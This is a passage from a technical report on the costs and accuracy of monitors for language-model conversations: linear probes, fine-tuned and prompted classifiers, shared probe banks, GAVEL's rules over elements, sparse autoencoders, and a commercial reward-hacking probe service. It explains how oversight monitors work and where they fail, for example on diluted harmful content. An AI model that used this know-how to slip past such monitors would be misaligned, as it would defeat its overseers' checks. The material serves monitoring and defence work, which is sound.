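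Converting the percentages to dollars shows which costs matter to a budget. Suppose the company rents a processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for $3 an hour, so 10¹⁸ operations cost about $2. At a million conversations a day, running the monitored model would cost about $213,000 a year. One hundred separate classifiers would add $2.4 million a year, one classifier with 100 labels would add $24,000, and 100 linear probes would add $2.50. Replacing the separate classifiers with either alternative would save about $2.4 million a year. But a company that already has the classifier with 100 labels would save only about $24,000 a year by switching to probes, which could easily be less than the engineering work would cost.

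### Attention, memory and delay

The table counts only multiplications by a model's weights. Attention adds an amount that grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) estimates the computation for a token at position L as

2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × entries per head × L

The heads are parts of a layer that attend to the text separately. In this model, the number of heads times the number of entries per head is 8,192, so the second term is about 2.6 million × L. Averaged over a 2,000-token conversation, this attention term adds 2% to the first term. Averaged over a conversation of about 107,000 tokens, it equals the first term, which doubles the total.

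McKenzie and colleagues used an equivalent formula but dropped the attention term because none of their texts exceeded 4,000 tokens. Including the term would make separate classifiers look somewhat worse on very long inputs, because attention accounts for a larger share of a small model's computation. At 100,000 tokens, the eight-billion-parameter classifier needs about 16% of the monitored model's computation instead of 11.4%.

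For appended questions, the length of the conversation matters much more. A 40-token question adds 20% to the computation for a 200-token message but only about 0.06% for a 100,000-token one. How often the company asks the question also matters. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* describes a system that repeatedly interrupts a model's reasoning to ask for a provisional answer. The interruptions added 43–83% to the computation, even though the system reused the stored text and limited each answer to 24 tokens. A monitor that asks a question every few sentences while the model writes could have the same problem.

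Linear probes have no attention term. Kramár and colleagues show that attention probes can avoid one too, even though they weight all the tokens against each other, by keeping a running result and updating it with each new token. The computation per token therefore stays constant, and the probe doesn't have to store earlier activations.

Memory can limit a system even when it does little arithmetic. At two bytes per weight, a thousand linear probes take up 16 megabytes. A thousand separate eight-billion-parameter classifiers take up 16 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 200 processors that hold 80 gigabytes each. Adapters would take up far less than separate classifiers.

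Reading activations out of the model also takes time. On a model with seven billion parameters, Gao found that capturing one layer caused no measurable delay with one input and a 0.067% delay with eight inputs at once. The captured activations took up 4–41 megabytes, depending on text length. The models differ, but 0.067% is more than five times the 0.012% in the table for a thousand probes. The shared cost s of a probe bank could therefore be larger than all the individual costs combined.

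A detector's delay depends on when it can run as well as how much computation it needs. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small separate classifier can check a prompt while the main model processes it, so users needn't wait longer for the first word. A question appended to the prompt can delay the reply because the main model must process the question too. When the company monitors replies, probes and branches add less delay because they can score each token as the model produces it, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass.

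That lag may not matter much if the classifier recognises harm from less text. Guan and colleagues measured how early in a reply each detector first raised an alarm. Among the harmful replies that each caught, the median first alarm came 3% of the way through for Qwen3Guard and 14% for the best probe. Qwen3Guard also caught slightly more of the harmful replies (95% against 91%), but it flagged 5.8% of harmless ones, compared with 1.7% for the probe.

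### How much computation building takes

The company computes a direction by running 100 texts of 200 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in total, through the monitored model. This takes 20,000 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or seven seconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Averaging and subtracting the activations adds almost no computation.

Fine-tuning takes more operations per parameter because, after the forward pass, the training software goes back through the network to calculate how each weight should change. *Know What You Need* (2026), a paper on reducing training memory, puts this backward pass at twice the computation of the forward pass. The total is then six operations per parameter per token instead of two. Training an eight-billion-parameter classifier once through 70,000 texts of 200 tokens each takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 28 minutes.

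If the activations don't fit in memory, the software can discard them during the forward pass and recompute them when it needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations from six to eight and the time to 37 minutes.

The next table shows that most of the gap between seven seconds and 28 minutes comes from the number of texts.

| What the company builds | Texts | Operations | Time |
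|---|---|---|---|
| Computed direction | 100 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 7 seconds |
| Linear probe | 500 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 35 seconds |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier | 500 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 12 seconds |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier | 70,000 | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 28 minutes |
| Linear probe | 70,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 82 minutes |

For the same number of texts, the probe takes about three times as much computation to build as the fine-tuned classifier, because each text has to go through a model with 70 billion parameters. If the probe reads layer 31 of 80, stopping there would cut the 82 minutes to 32.

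The company can also reuse the activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) generated replies, the step that took the most computation, only once for each model and dataset, then used the stored activations for many probes. One set of harmless texts can likewise supply the negative examples for hundreds of concepts, while separate fine-tuned classifiers have to process those texts again for every concept.

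Once the activations exist, fitting a linear probe takes very little compute. If the company stores one averaged activation for each of 3,175 texts, a thousand training steps take about 10¹¹ operations, fewer than the monitored model needs for a single token. The company can therefore repeat the fit many times. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, with a median of 0.3, far less than the improvement from choosing a better design.

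These times assume that the processor is always busy. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 texts, averaging about 100 tokens each, for up to ten passes. By the same arithmetic, this should take at most 16 minutes, but it took about two hours. They loaded only two texts at a time, which probably left much of the processor idle. Even so, two hours at $3 an hour cost $6.

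Failed attempts cost more than the final run. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including earlier versions of the data, failed experiments and debugging. Debugging cost the most for the fine-tuned models, for which they tried larger machines. A company's first few concepts will therefore probably cost much more than the formula predicts, until it has a working procedure.

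### The price of examples

For most new concepts, the examples will cost more than the computation that turns them into a detector. A language model can write the examples for very little. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists prices as of 10 November 2026 for several models available to companies through an online service. GPT-6 Luna, the least expensive, cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10, and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40.

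Suppose a model reads 300 tokens of instructions and writes a 200-token example. It then reads the example and the company's definition of the concept, 500 tokens in total, and writes a 100-token assessment. For each example, the model therefore reads 800 tokens and writes 300.

| Model | 500 examples | 8,000 examples | 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.12 | $1.84 | $16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.30 | $37 | $322 |
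| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9.20 | $147 | $1,288 |

The price is higher if the model reasons at length before it answers, because services charge for those tokens too. The company will also discard some examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each text's stakes from 1 to 10 and state its confidence, then removed texts with a rating between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. If half the examples fail such a test, each usable one costs twice as much.

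Human checking costs far more than computing. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs a minute per example, checking 500 examples costs $500. GPT-6.1 Sol would write and check them for $2.30, and running them through the monitored model would cost $0.03. Some concepts require specialists, who are more expensive. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label their short attacks and the harmless security questions that resemble them.

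The company can save most of this money if a language model's labels are good enough. McKenzie and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels by having two people judge each text. The two agreed with each other on whether the stakes were high or low 78% of the time, and each agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, so having people label everything would hardly have made the labels more consistent. But agreement was only 75% on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, many of which required knowledge of a particular culture. A company could have people check 50 of its 500 examples for $50 and pay for more only where they often disagree with the model.

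Synthetic examples are less useful when the concept depends on data that a language model can't imitate well, such as medical images. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) describes concept labels as expensive, slow to obtain and rarely available in large numbers from a single source. Its method lets institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without exchanging data. Each institution trains only the parts for concepts it has labelled. This divides the labelling among institutions, but someone still has to label every concept.

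### One sentence to build, one reading to run

A prompted classifier avoids most of this work. To add tax scams, the company writes a sentence such as "Flag conversations in which someone pretends to be a tax official and threatens the victim." If the definition is too broad, the company edits the sentence, whereas a probe might need new labels for hundreds of texts.

OpenAI has made this approach central to its own monitoring. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that checks outputs against a detailed written policy, and announces open models that other companies can use the same way. For some launches around 2025, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computation to safety reasoning. For subjects like biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the relevant content so that Safety Reasoner doesn't have to process all of it.

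A larger model isn't necessarily a better classifier. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the open models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both had F1 scores of 82.9% on a public moderation dataset, while the much more capable GPT-5 scored 79.8%. The report also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model that reasons from a policy, and that this reasoning can take a lot of time and computation.

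Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help either. McKenzie and colleagues had models think step by step before judging whether a conversation had high stakes. This raised the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama failed to give a valid answer 77% of the time. A company should therefore first test a short prompt that asks for an immediate verdict, which also costs the least to run.

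### When to use a language model instead

Joshua Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes, thinks people should usually classify with a language model rather than a probe, with four exceptions.

1. Probes are extremely fast and take little computation when they read activations that the monitored model is producing anyway.
2. A model's answers may be untrustworthy for concepts like deception, or whether the model knows that someone is testing it. A probe doesn't have to rely on what the model says.
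3. A model may have the relevant knowledge even though nobody can find a prompt that brings it out. Training examples can then define the concept better than a description can.
4. A model may be bad at stating how confident it is. Engels points to research in which probes for truthfulness sometimes beat the model's own answers, mainly because their probabilities were more accurate.

Good evidence supports his general rule when a company has no labelled examples from the traffic it will monitor. In that situation, the best prompted models outperformed the probes from both Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues.

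The third exception may apply quite often once a company has suitable labels. After training on similar texts, probes beat prompted models on the company reports in Hazenoot and colleagues' study, and Oldfield and colleagues' probes beat GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini on harmful prompts.

Better wording can't always close this gap. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their prompt for detecting cyberattacks, some with added instructions to correct known mistakes. None had both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than the original. The new wordings mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, as moving a threshold does. Small models are more sensitive to wording, so a company that chooses one to save money will probably have to try several prompts.

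The first exception covers any company with enough traffic. The amount needed depends on the price of the language model and the cost of the examples.

### The traffic at which a probe pays for itself

Suppose a probe costs $500 more to build than a prompt because of the 500 checked examples it needs. Both also need labelled conversations for testing, but that cost is the same for each. The prompted classifier reads a 2,000-token conversation with 200 tokens of instructions and writes a ten-token verdict. With GPT-6 Luna, this costs 2,200 × $0.0000001 + 10 × $0.0000005 = $0.000225 per conversation. The probe's running cost is negligible, so it recovers the extra $500 after 500 / 0.000225 ≈ 2.2 million conversations.

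| Prompted model | Cost per conversation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | $0.00045 | 1.1 million conversations |
| GPT-6 Luna, November 2026 | $0.00023 | 2.2 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, November 2026 | $0.0045 | 110,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $0.018 | 28,000 |

The first row's prices, $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, come from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. The break-even volume doubled in under four months because the price of OpenAI's least expensive model halved. The volume will keep rising if prices keep falling and human reviewers' wages don't. Reasoning lowers the break-even volume, from 2.2 million to about one million if GPT-6 Luna writes 500 tokens before each verdict.

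The calculation so far assumes that the company can already read activations. If it can't, it has to recover the set-up cost F as well. With b for the extra building cost per concept and p for the price of one prompted reading, the break-even number of conversations is

n = (F + Kb) / (Kp)

Suppose the set-up cost, F, is $50,000. With GPT-6 Luna, a company monitoring one concept then needs 224 million conversations to justify a probe. The number falls to 24 million for ten concepts, 4.4 million for 100 and 2.4 million for 1,000. The set-up cost therefore determines whether a probe is worthwhile for a company with one or two concepts, but hardly affects the choice for one with a thousand.

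This comparison still favours probes too much if one prompt can cover many concepts. A list of 100 definitions with 30 tokens each adds only 3,000 tokens, so one reading for all 100 concepts costs about $0.0005, while a hundred separate readings would cost $0.0225. With the single prompt, probes for the 100 concepts break even after almost 200 million conversations instead of 4.4 million. A service with a million conversations a day would take about six and a half months to reach that point, instead of less than five days. But a model that checks 100 definitions at once may overlook some of them, so the company would have to test the long prompt on every concept. Probes may also have further costs, since a second detector or a person has to deal with their false alarms.

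A company can write a prompt on the day a new concern arises and switch to a probe if traffic approaches the break-even volume. If it saves the conversations that the language model flags, along with some that it clears, it will already have examples from its own users, and people will need to check only some of them before the company trains the probe. They should check cleared conversations as well as flagged ones, because otherwise the probe will learn to miss the same scams as the prompt.

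## Sharing one probe bank among many concepts

Once a company has replaced a few prompts with probes, later probes can reuse much of the work that went into the first ones. A probe bank is a set of probes that all read the same activations of one model. The probes share the software that captures the activations, the stored activations, a collection of harmless texts, and one covariance matrix that can correct every direction in the bank. Each new concept still needs its own positive examples, harmless texts that resemble them, and tests.

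### One row per concept

If the company stacks the weights of K linear probes as the rows of a matrix W, and puts their constants in a list b, a single matrix multiplication gives all K scores for an activation x:

s = Wx + b

Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the constants are zero, and the bank has the rows (3, 1) for threats and (−1, 4) for taxation. The scores are 7 for threats and 2 for taxation. To add flattery, the company appends a third row, say (1, −1), which gives a score of 1 and leaves the first two scores unchanged.

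With 1,000 concepts and activations of 8,192 numbers, W has 8.2 million entries. Processors do this multiplication efficiently because they can load the matrix once and apply it to every token of many conversations together. If the verdict depends on each concept's highest score, the bank only has to store 1,000 numbers per conversation and update them as new tokens arrive.

Sharing a bank works only if the probes read the same activations. If threats are easiest to detect at layer 20 and invented citations at layer 60, the company has to capture activations from both layers and keep a matrix for each. A probe that needs its own question added after the text can't share the bank, because the question produces new activations that no other probe uses. A company may be better off using a slightly worse layer for some concepts than capturing a dozen layers.

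### Storing activations

Suppose the company collects 30,000 texts of 500 tokens each, or 15 million tokens. At 16 kilobytes per activation, storing one layer's activations for every token takes about 246 gigabytes. Storing one averaged activation per text takes about 0.5 gigabytes. Each additional layer adds the same amount.

At the rate McKenzie and colleagues reported, storing 246 gigabytes costs about $6 a month. A million conversations a day, each with 2,000 tokens, would produce 33 terabytes of activations a day, and keeping 30 days of them would cost almost $24,000 a month. The averages for the same 30 days would take up 492 gigabytes and cost about $12 a month.

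Keeping the averages lets the company apply a new concept to old conversations. If it learns of a new kind of tax scam today, it can score last month's 30 million conversations with one row of weights. The arithmetic is trivial, and reading the file takes about four minutes at two gigabytes a second. The search will miss short harmful passages in long conversations because averaging hides them, so the company might also keep the full activations for a small sample. Activations can reveal a lot about the text they came from, so they need the same protection as the conversations.

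### One set of harmless texts

The 30,000 texts can serve as negative examples for every concept, but some will contain the concept the company is looking for. Perhaps three contain tax scams, while 5% (1,500 texts) might contain medical advice.

For a computed direction, this does surprisingly little harm. Let μ₊ be the average activation with the concept, μ₋ the average without it, and π the share of supposedly harmless texts that contain it. The average of the harmless set is then (1 − π)μ₋ + πμ₊, and the computed direction is

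w = μ₊ − [(1 − π)μ₋ + πμ₊] = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If the stray examples resemble the labelled ones, π = 5% makes the direction 5% shorter but doesn't change where it points. The stray examples affect a trained probe more. If the company has 200 labelled examples of medical advice, the training set also contains 1,500 examples of it with the wrong label. With either method, a company that lets 1% of the "harmless" texts exceed the threshold will set it too high and miss most medical advice. A simple remedy is to score the whole set with a first version of the probe and have a person or a language model check the highest-scoring texts.

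The shared set also can't replace harmless texts that closely resemble the concept, because a random sample of traffic may contain hardly any.

### One covariance matrix

The correction for uneven variance requires far more examples than a new concept usually has, but the company can estimate the covariance matrix Σ from the 30,000 harmless texts and use it for every concept:

W = MΣ⁻¹

Each row of M is one concept's average activation minus the harmless average. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 9 and 1. Dividing each entry by its variance turns one concept's difference of (3, 1) into (0.33, 1) and another's difference of (9, 2) into (1, 2).

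Estimating Σ from the stored averages takes about 2 × 10¹² multiplications, as many as a model with 70 billion parameters needs for 29 tokens. Inverting Σ takes roughly as many as the model needs for another eight tokens, and the matrix takes up 268 megabytes at four bytes per entry. After that, correcting each new direction takes 67 million multiplications, far fewer than the model needs for one token.

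Sharing Σ assumes that activations scatter around the concept's average the same way they scatter around the harmless average. This may be wrong for a concept that appears in only a few stereotyped forms. If the company later re-estimates Σ from newer traffic, every direction in the bank changes and every threshold needs checking, so it should keep one version of Σ fixed until it has a good reason to rebuild the whole bank. It should also compare the corrected directions with the plain ones, because the correction made some detectors worse in earlier experiments.

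### Rules over reusable elements

A bank becomes more useful if the company can combine its detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues built GAVEL around this idea in January 2026. The system detects 23 "cognitive elements", each a small piece of what a model may be doing or discussing as it writes. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as building trust, six are behaviours, such as threatening or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation. GAVEL uses logical rules to combine these elements into definitions of nine kinds of misuse.

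| Misuse | What has to appear in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content, and either personal information or an instruction to click or provide something |
| SQL injection | Writing a database query, and incorrect query syntax |
| Delusions | Conspiratorial claims, and either emotional engagement, posing as a human or sycophancy |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Creating content, LGBTQ topics, and either threats or hate speech |
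| Racism | Creating content, ethnicity, and either threats or hate speech |
| Election propaganda | Creating content, and electoral politics |
| Tax scam | Threats, and taxation |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement, either payment tools or an instruction to the user, and either building trust or posing as a human |
| Online-shopping scam | Personal information, payment tools, and an instruction to the user |

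Nine misuse types required 23 elements, so the company would initially build more detectors than if it made one for each type. The saving comes from reusing elements across rules. Fourteen of the 23 appear in more than one rule, and "creating content" appears in four. The other nine elements, including taxation and incorrect query syntax, each appear in only one rule so far.

For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts, such as threatening sentences. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran them through Mistral-7B and recorded activations from a block of middle and later layers. They then trained a single detector on all the elements together, using a small recurrent network that reads the activations in five-token segments and carries information from each segment to the next. The detector returns 23 probabilities, and several can be high at once. Although each training text illustrated only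 one element, more than half of the evaluation conversations contained tokens on which several elements exceeded their thresholds.

The system keeps a list of every element that has appeared so far in the conversation and applies the rules to that list. The detector uses about 150 megabytes of memory. Its delay of 0.21 milliseconds per token covers all nine rules, since checking a logical rule takes almost no time.

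A company that wants an adjustable threshold for a whole rule can combine the probabilities of the rule's elements. For a rule that needs k elements at once, Rozenfeld and colleagues multiply the elements' probabilities and take the kth root. If threats and taxation both have a probability of 0.9, the tax-scam score is √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9. If the probability of a threat is only 0.01, the score falls to about 0.09. An ordinary average would give 0.46, which might trigger an alarm for any conversation about tax.

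### How well the rules worked

The test set had 100 misuse conversations and 500 related but harmless ones for each of the nine types. For comparison, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each type as a whole instead of its elements, using activations from 1,000 misuse conversations per type. The table below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of misuse conversations that a detector flags and the share of harmless ones that it doesn't.

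| Measure | Classifier for whole misuse types | Rules over elements |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| Average false positive rate | 7% | Below 0.5% |
| False positives, phishing | 35% | 0% |
| False positives, elections | 12% | 2% |
| False positives, tax scams | 1% | 2% |

Much of the difference comes from phishing. Without it, the classifier's average false positive rate would be 3–4%. The classifier was also a weak baseline, because it was one network for all nine types of misuse and was trained only on misuse examples. GAVEL didn't train on harmless conversations either, but a company building separate probes would normally include them, and we can't tell from this experiment how the rules would compare with nine such probes.

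When told in words what to look for, GPT-4 did as well as the rules on ordinary misuse conversations. But when the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those about election interference, while the rules still caught more than 85% in every category. A likely reason is that an element stays on the list once it has appeared, however much harmless text follows.

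The same memory can cause false alarms in long conversations. A user might ask for a threatening letter from a villain in a novel and, an hour later, ask how to fill in a tax return. Both elements of the tax-scam rule have then appeared, though they are unrelated. Some rules are also broader than their names suggest. The election rule doesn't check for bias or persuasion, so a neutral article on voter turnout would probably trigger it. That may suit a company that wants its model to write nothing about elections, but not one that wants to detect only propaganda.

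The false positive rate was much higher on conversations from outside the test set. When Rozenfeld and colleagues ran the system on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it flagged 8.8% of them. On a collection of everyday dialogues, it flagged 0.8%. At 8.8%, a service with a million conversations a day would get 88,000 alarms a day. Nine rules that each independently flag 1% of conversations would together flag 8.6%, so a rate this high doesn't require any single rule to be very inaccurate. Another experiment in the same study found false positive rates of 14% for online-shopping scams and 9% for racism. The near-zero average on the test set therefore seems to depend on how the researchers set up that test.

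### Adding a rule and adding an element

Suppose the company wants to catch extortion by gift card. GAVEL already detects threats and payment tools, so the company can write the rule "threats AND payment tools" and test it the same day, without new training texts or changes to the detector.

Adding a subject outside the 23 elements takes more work. In one experiment, Rozenfeld and colleagues wanted to detect a model that slips advertising for itself into medical advice, so they looked for trust-building together with healthcare. Healthcare isn't among the 23 elements. To add it, a company has to obtain about 300 texts, run them through the model and retrain the detector. As with any classifier that has many labels, the company then has to retest all 24 elements and every rule that uses them. In return, it can catch things that a reader of the text tends to miss. The rule caught 73% of the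 hidden advertising, compared with 24% for GPT-4.

The company could limit the retesting by keeping the rules but detecting each element with a separate linear probe, each with its own row of W. Adding healthcare would then require only one new row. GAVEL allows any kind of classifier, but it is not known whether linear probes would recognise the elements as accurately as the recurrent network.

The choice of elements matters as much as the detector. Splitting "hate speech" into ten elements, one for each target group, makes the rules long and requires separate texts for each element, while using one element for everything offensive makes the rules less precise. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from a specific misuse, such as a financial scam over the phone, and identifying the few activities and topics that make it up. They also published a tool in which language models propose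 the elements, write the rules and generate the texts. On existing test sets, detectors made this way caught 97% of politically risky texts and an average of 94.5% of hate speech.

### 512 concepts at under a minute each

"Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", published in *Science* in February 2026 by a team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, shows that a large collection of concepts takes little computing. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the team worked with 512 concepts, each of which took under a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples. The concepts fall into five classes and, according to MIT News, include a fear of buttons, the expertise of a medievalist, a boastful mood, a preference for Kuala Lumpur, and the persona of Ada Lovelace.

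At one minute per concept, 512 concepts take about eight and a half hours, which costs about $26 at $3 an hour. The examples cost more. With 500 examples per concept, having GPT-6.1 Sol write and check them would cost about $1,200 at November 2026 prices. Having people check them at $1 per example would cost $256,000.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe the method in more detail in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the study. They used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. At every layer, they trained a non-linear predictor on the last token's activation, found the directions in which small changes to the activation affected the prediction most, and projected the activation onto those directions. A final predictor combined the projections from all the layers into one verdict.

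This method can find directions that averaging misses. Suppose an activation's first entry is 3 or −3, equally often, when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The first entry averages zero in both classes, so the difference in means misses the concept. A non-linear predictor can learn f = x₁²/9, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Its slope along the first entry is 2/3 at x₁ = 3 and −2/3 at x₁ = −3. These slopes average to zero, but their squares average to 4/9. Beaglehole and colleagues average the products of each pair of slopes over the training examples, collect these averages in a matrix, and take its leading eigenvectors. In this example, the leading eigenvector points along the first entry. They repeat the fit several times, each time giving more weight to the directions they have just found.

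The next table shows the accuracy of several detectors of invented content. All of them except GPT-4o read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. In the second test, the researchers took directions learned from answers to questions and applied them to hallucinations in general.

| Detector | Invented answers | Transfer to general hallucinations | FAVA dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
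| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Non-linear method, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% |
| Non-linear method, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 65.2% | 65.2% | 66.9% |

On the first test, a logistic regression on one layer was within a point of the best method. The other methods did much better than it when the test changed, but logistic regression got most of that improvement too when it used all the layers. For a probe bank, this suggests trying several layers before trying a more complicated predictor. On a fourth test, which sorted user questions into six kinds, the non-linear method with one layer did best at 70.2%, but the test sets had only 50 questions, too few to show that it is better than linear regression, which scored 68.6%.

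Reading every layer makes the bank larger. In a model with 80 layers, the averages for 30,000 texts take up 39 gigabytes, compared with 0.5 for a single layer. Running the detectors adds little computation because they read only the last token. With one direction per layer, projecting onto 1,000 concepts' directions takes about 1% of the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one token. A monitor that checks every token of a reply would add that 1% for each token.

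The researchers used the 512 concepts for steering, and the earlier version of the study tested detection on seven public benchmarks, so these results don't show that all 512 concepts have working monitors. A direction that makes a model boastful may still be poor at detecting boastful text, as the experiments with steering adapters showed.

### Dictionaries learned in advance

Every detector so far has needed examples of its concept before the company could build it. A sparse autoencoder offers a different bargain: the company trains a large dictionary of directions without any labels, then looks up a concept when it needs one. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

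z = ReLU(Ex + c), x̂ = Dz + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ. The second term penalises large feature values, so most features are zero for any given token. Ideally, each nonzero feature stands for something recognisable, such as a threat or a French sentence.

To find a feature for threats, the company can search descriptions that a language model wrote of each feature from the texts that activate it most. It can also run a few dozen threats and harmless texts through the dictionary and pick the feature that best separates them. The second method was far more accurate on *AxBench*, but it needs labels, and a simple difference in means computed using labels did slightly better. The company can also train a probe on the feature values instead of the raw activations.

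Once the company has chosen a feature, running it is very cheap. In the formula above, each feature value depends on only one row of E, so the company can compute that row alone, and the feature then works like a linear probe with a built-in threshold. Running the entire dictionary costs more. With 65,536 features and activations of 8,192 numbers, it takes 537 million multiplications per token, or 0.8% of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs. (Some dictionaries keep only the largest few feature values, which requires computing all of them first.)

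Building the dictionary, which happens before the first lookup, takes the most computing and storage. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful dictionary on a small model, but an initial analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, needed activations for 3 billion tokens. One layer's activations filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting the activations at 100 tokens a second would take 347 days of nonstop processing, so Goodfire had to build much faster software.

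For the example model with 70 billion parameters, the ideal cost is about $1,600. Running 3 billion tokens through the model takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 292 hours or about $875 at the rates used before. Training a dictionary of 65,536 features once through the data adds about $40. Describing all the features costs about $690 if GPT-6.1 Sol reads 5,000 tokens of examples per feature and writes a 50-token description. Real projects will cost several times more, since processors are rarely busy all the time and the first dictionary usually has to be replaced. Even so, a dictionary that replaced $500 of human labelling per concept would pay for itself within about a dozen concepts. It may not replace the labelling, though, because a concept can be missing from the dictionary or split across several features, such as legal threats and threats of violence, and only labelled examples will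 reveal this.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests whether dictionaries help to train better probes. It compares probes on feature values with ordinary probes under conditions that ought to favour a dictionary: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. The dictionary probes were more accurate on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing from the full set for each dataset, didn't consistently improve accuracy. This may be because the dictionary never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so a probe on feature values can't use whatever the dictionary leaves out.

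A dictionary did help the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which wanted to find personal information, such as names and addresses, before its system passed a user's text to an outside provider. According to Latent Space, a publication and podcast on AI engineering, the detector had to mark individual tokens in both English and Japanese, and the developers had to train it on synthetic texts because they couldn't use real customer data. Goodfire, which worked with Rakuten on the detector, found that probes on dictionary features carried over to real texts better than probes on raw activations. Perhaps the features left out some quirks of the synthetic texts that an ordinary probe would have learned.

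One deployment isn't enough to settle the question, and Latent Space also lists personal information among the subjects where dictionary features sometimes do worse than raw activations. If someone has already published a dictionary for the company's model, trying it takes little extra work, because the same labelled examples can train both kinds of probe. But there is little reason to train a new dictionary just to detect a list of known concepts.

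### Single neurons and decoders

A network's own neurons may serve as a dictionary that needs no training. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds to the current token. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and their effect on the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They could therefore be useful when the company has a description of a new concept but no examples yet. Decoders are more flexible. A decoder is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and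 answer questions about them, such as whether the model is posing as a tax official. Adding a concept takes one sentence, as it does with a prompted classifier, but every question needs another run of the decoder. The company would therefore probably use it only on conversations already flagged by a detector that needs less compute.

### A commercial bank on Kimi K3

In September 2026, Goodfire presented its reward-hacking probes as a way to catch cheating in real time. In October it offered a monitoring service for Kimi K3, a newer model in the same family as Kimi K2. According to the company, the service runs four probes at once, slows the model by less than 2%, and costs $185 per million exchanges. For the same volume, Goodfire puts the cost of two external monitors, which process the text separately, at $5,420 (29 times as much) and about $200,000 (about 1,080 times as much).

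Computing the probes can account for almost none of the $185. On the example model, a hundred linear probes would add less than a cent to the cost of a million conversations of 2,000 tokens, and even a 2% slowdown would add about $12. Kimi K3 is probably more expensive to run than the example model, the exchanges may be longer, and the price may include capturing the activations, support and profit. If most of the price covers shared work, a fifth probe should add very little to Goodfire's costs, but customers can't tell from these figures what they would pay for one.

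The saving also depends on which external monitor a customer would otherwise use. At November prices, checking a million 2,000-token conversations for one concept would cost $4,500 with GPT-6.1 Sol, close to the cheaper of Goodfire's two comparisons. With GPT-6 Luna it would cost $225, or about $240 with all four concepts in one prompt. For a company with short conversations and an inexpensive model that handles its concepts well, paying $185 instead would be only a small improvement. When agents read hundreds of thousands of tokens in a session, the external monitor has to read all of them again, so the price gap widens as sessions get longer unless the price of the service rises just as fast.

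## Testing, false alarms and model updates

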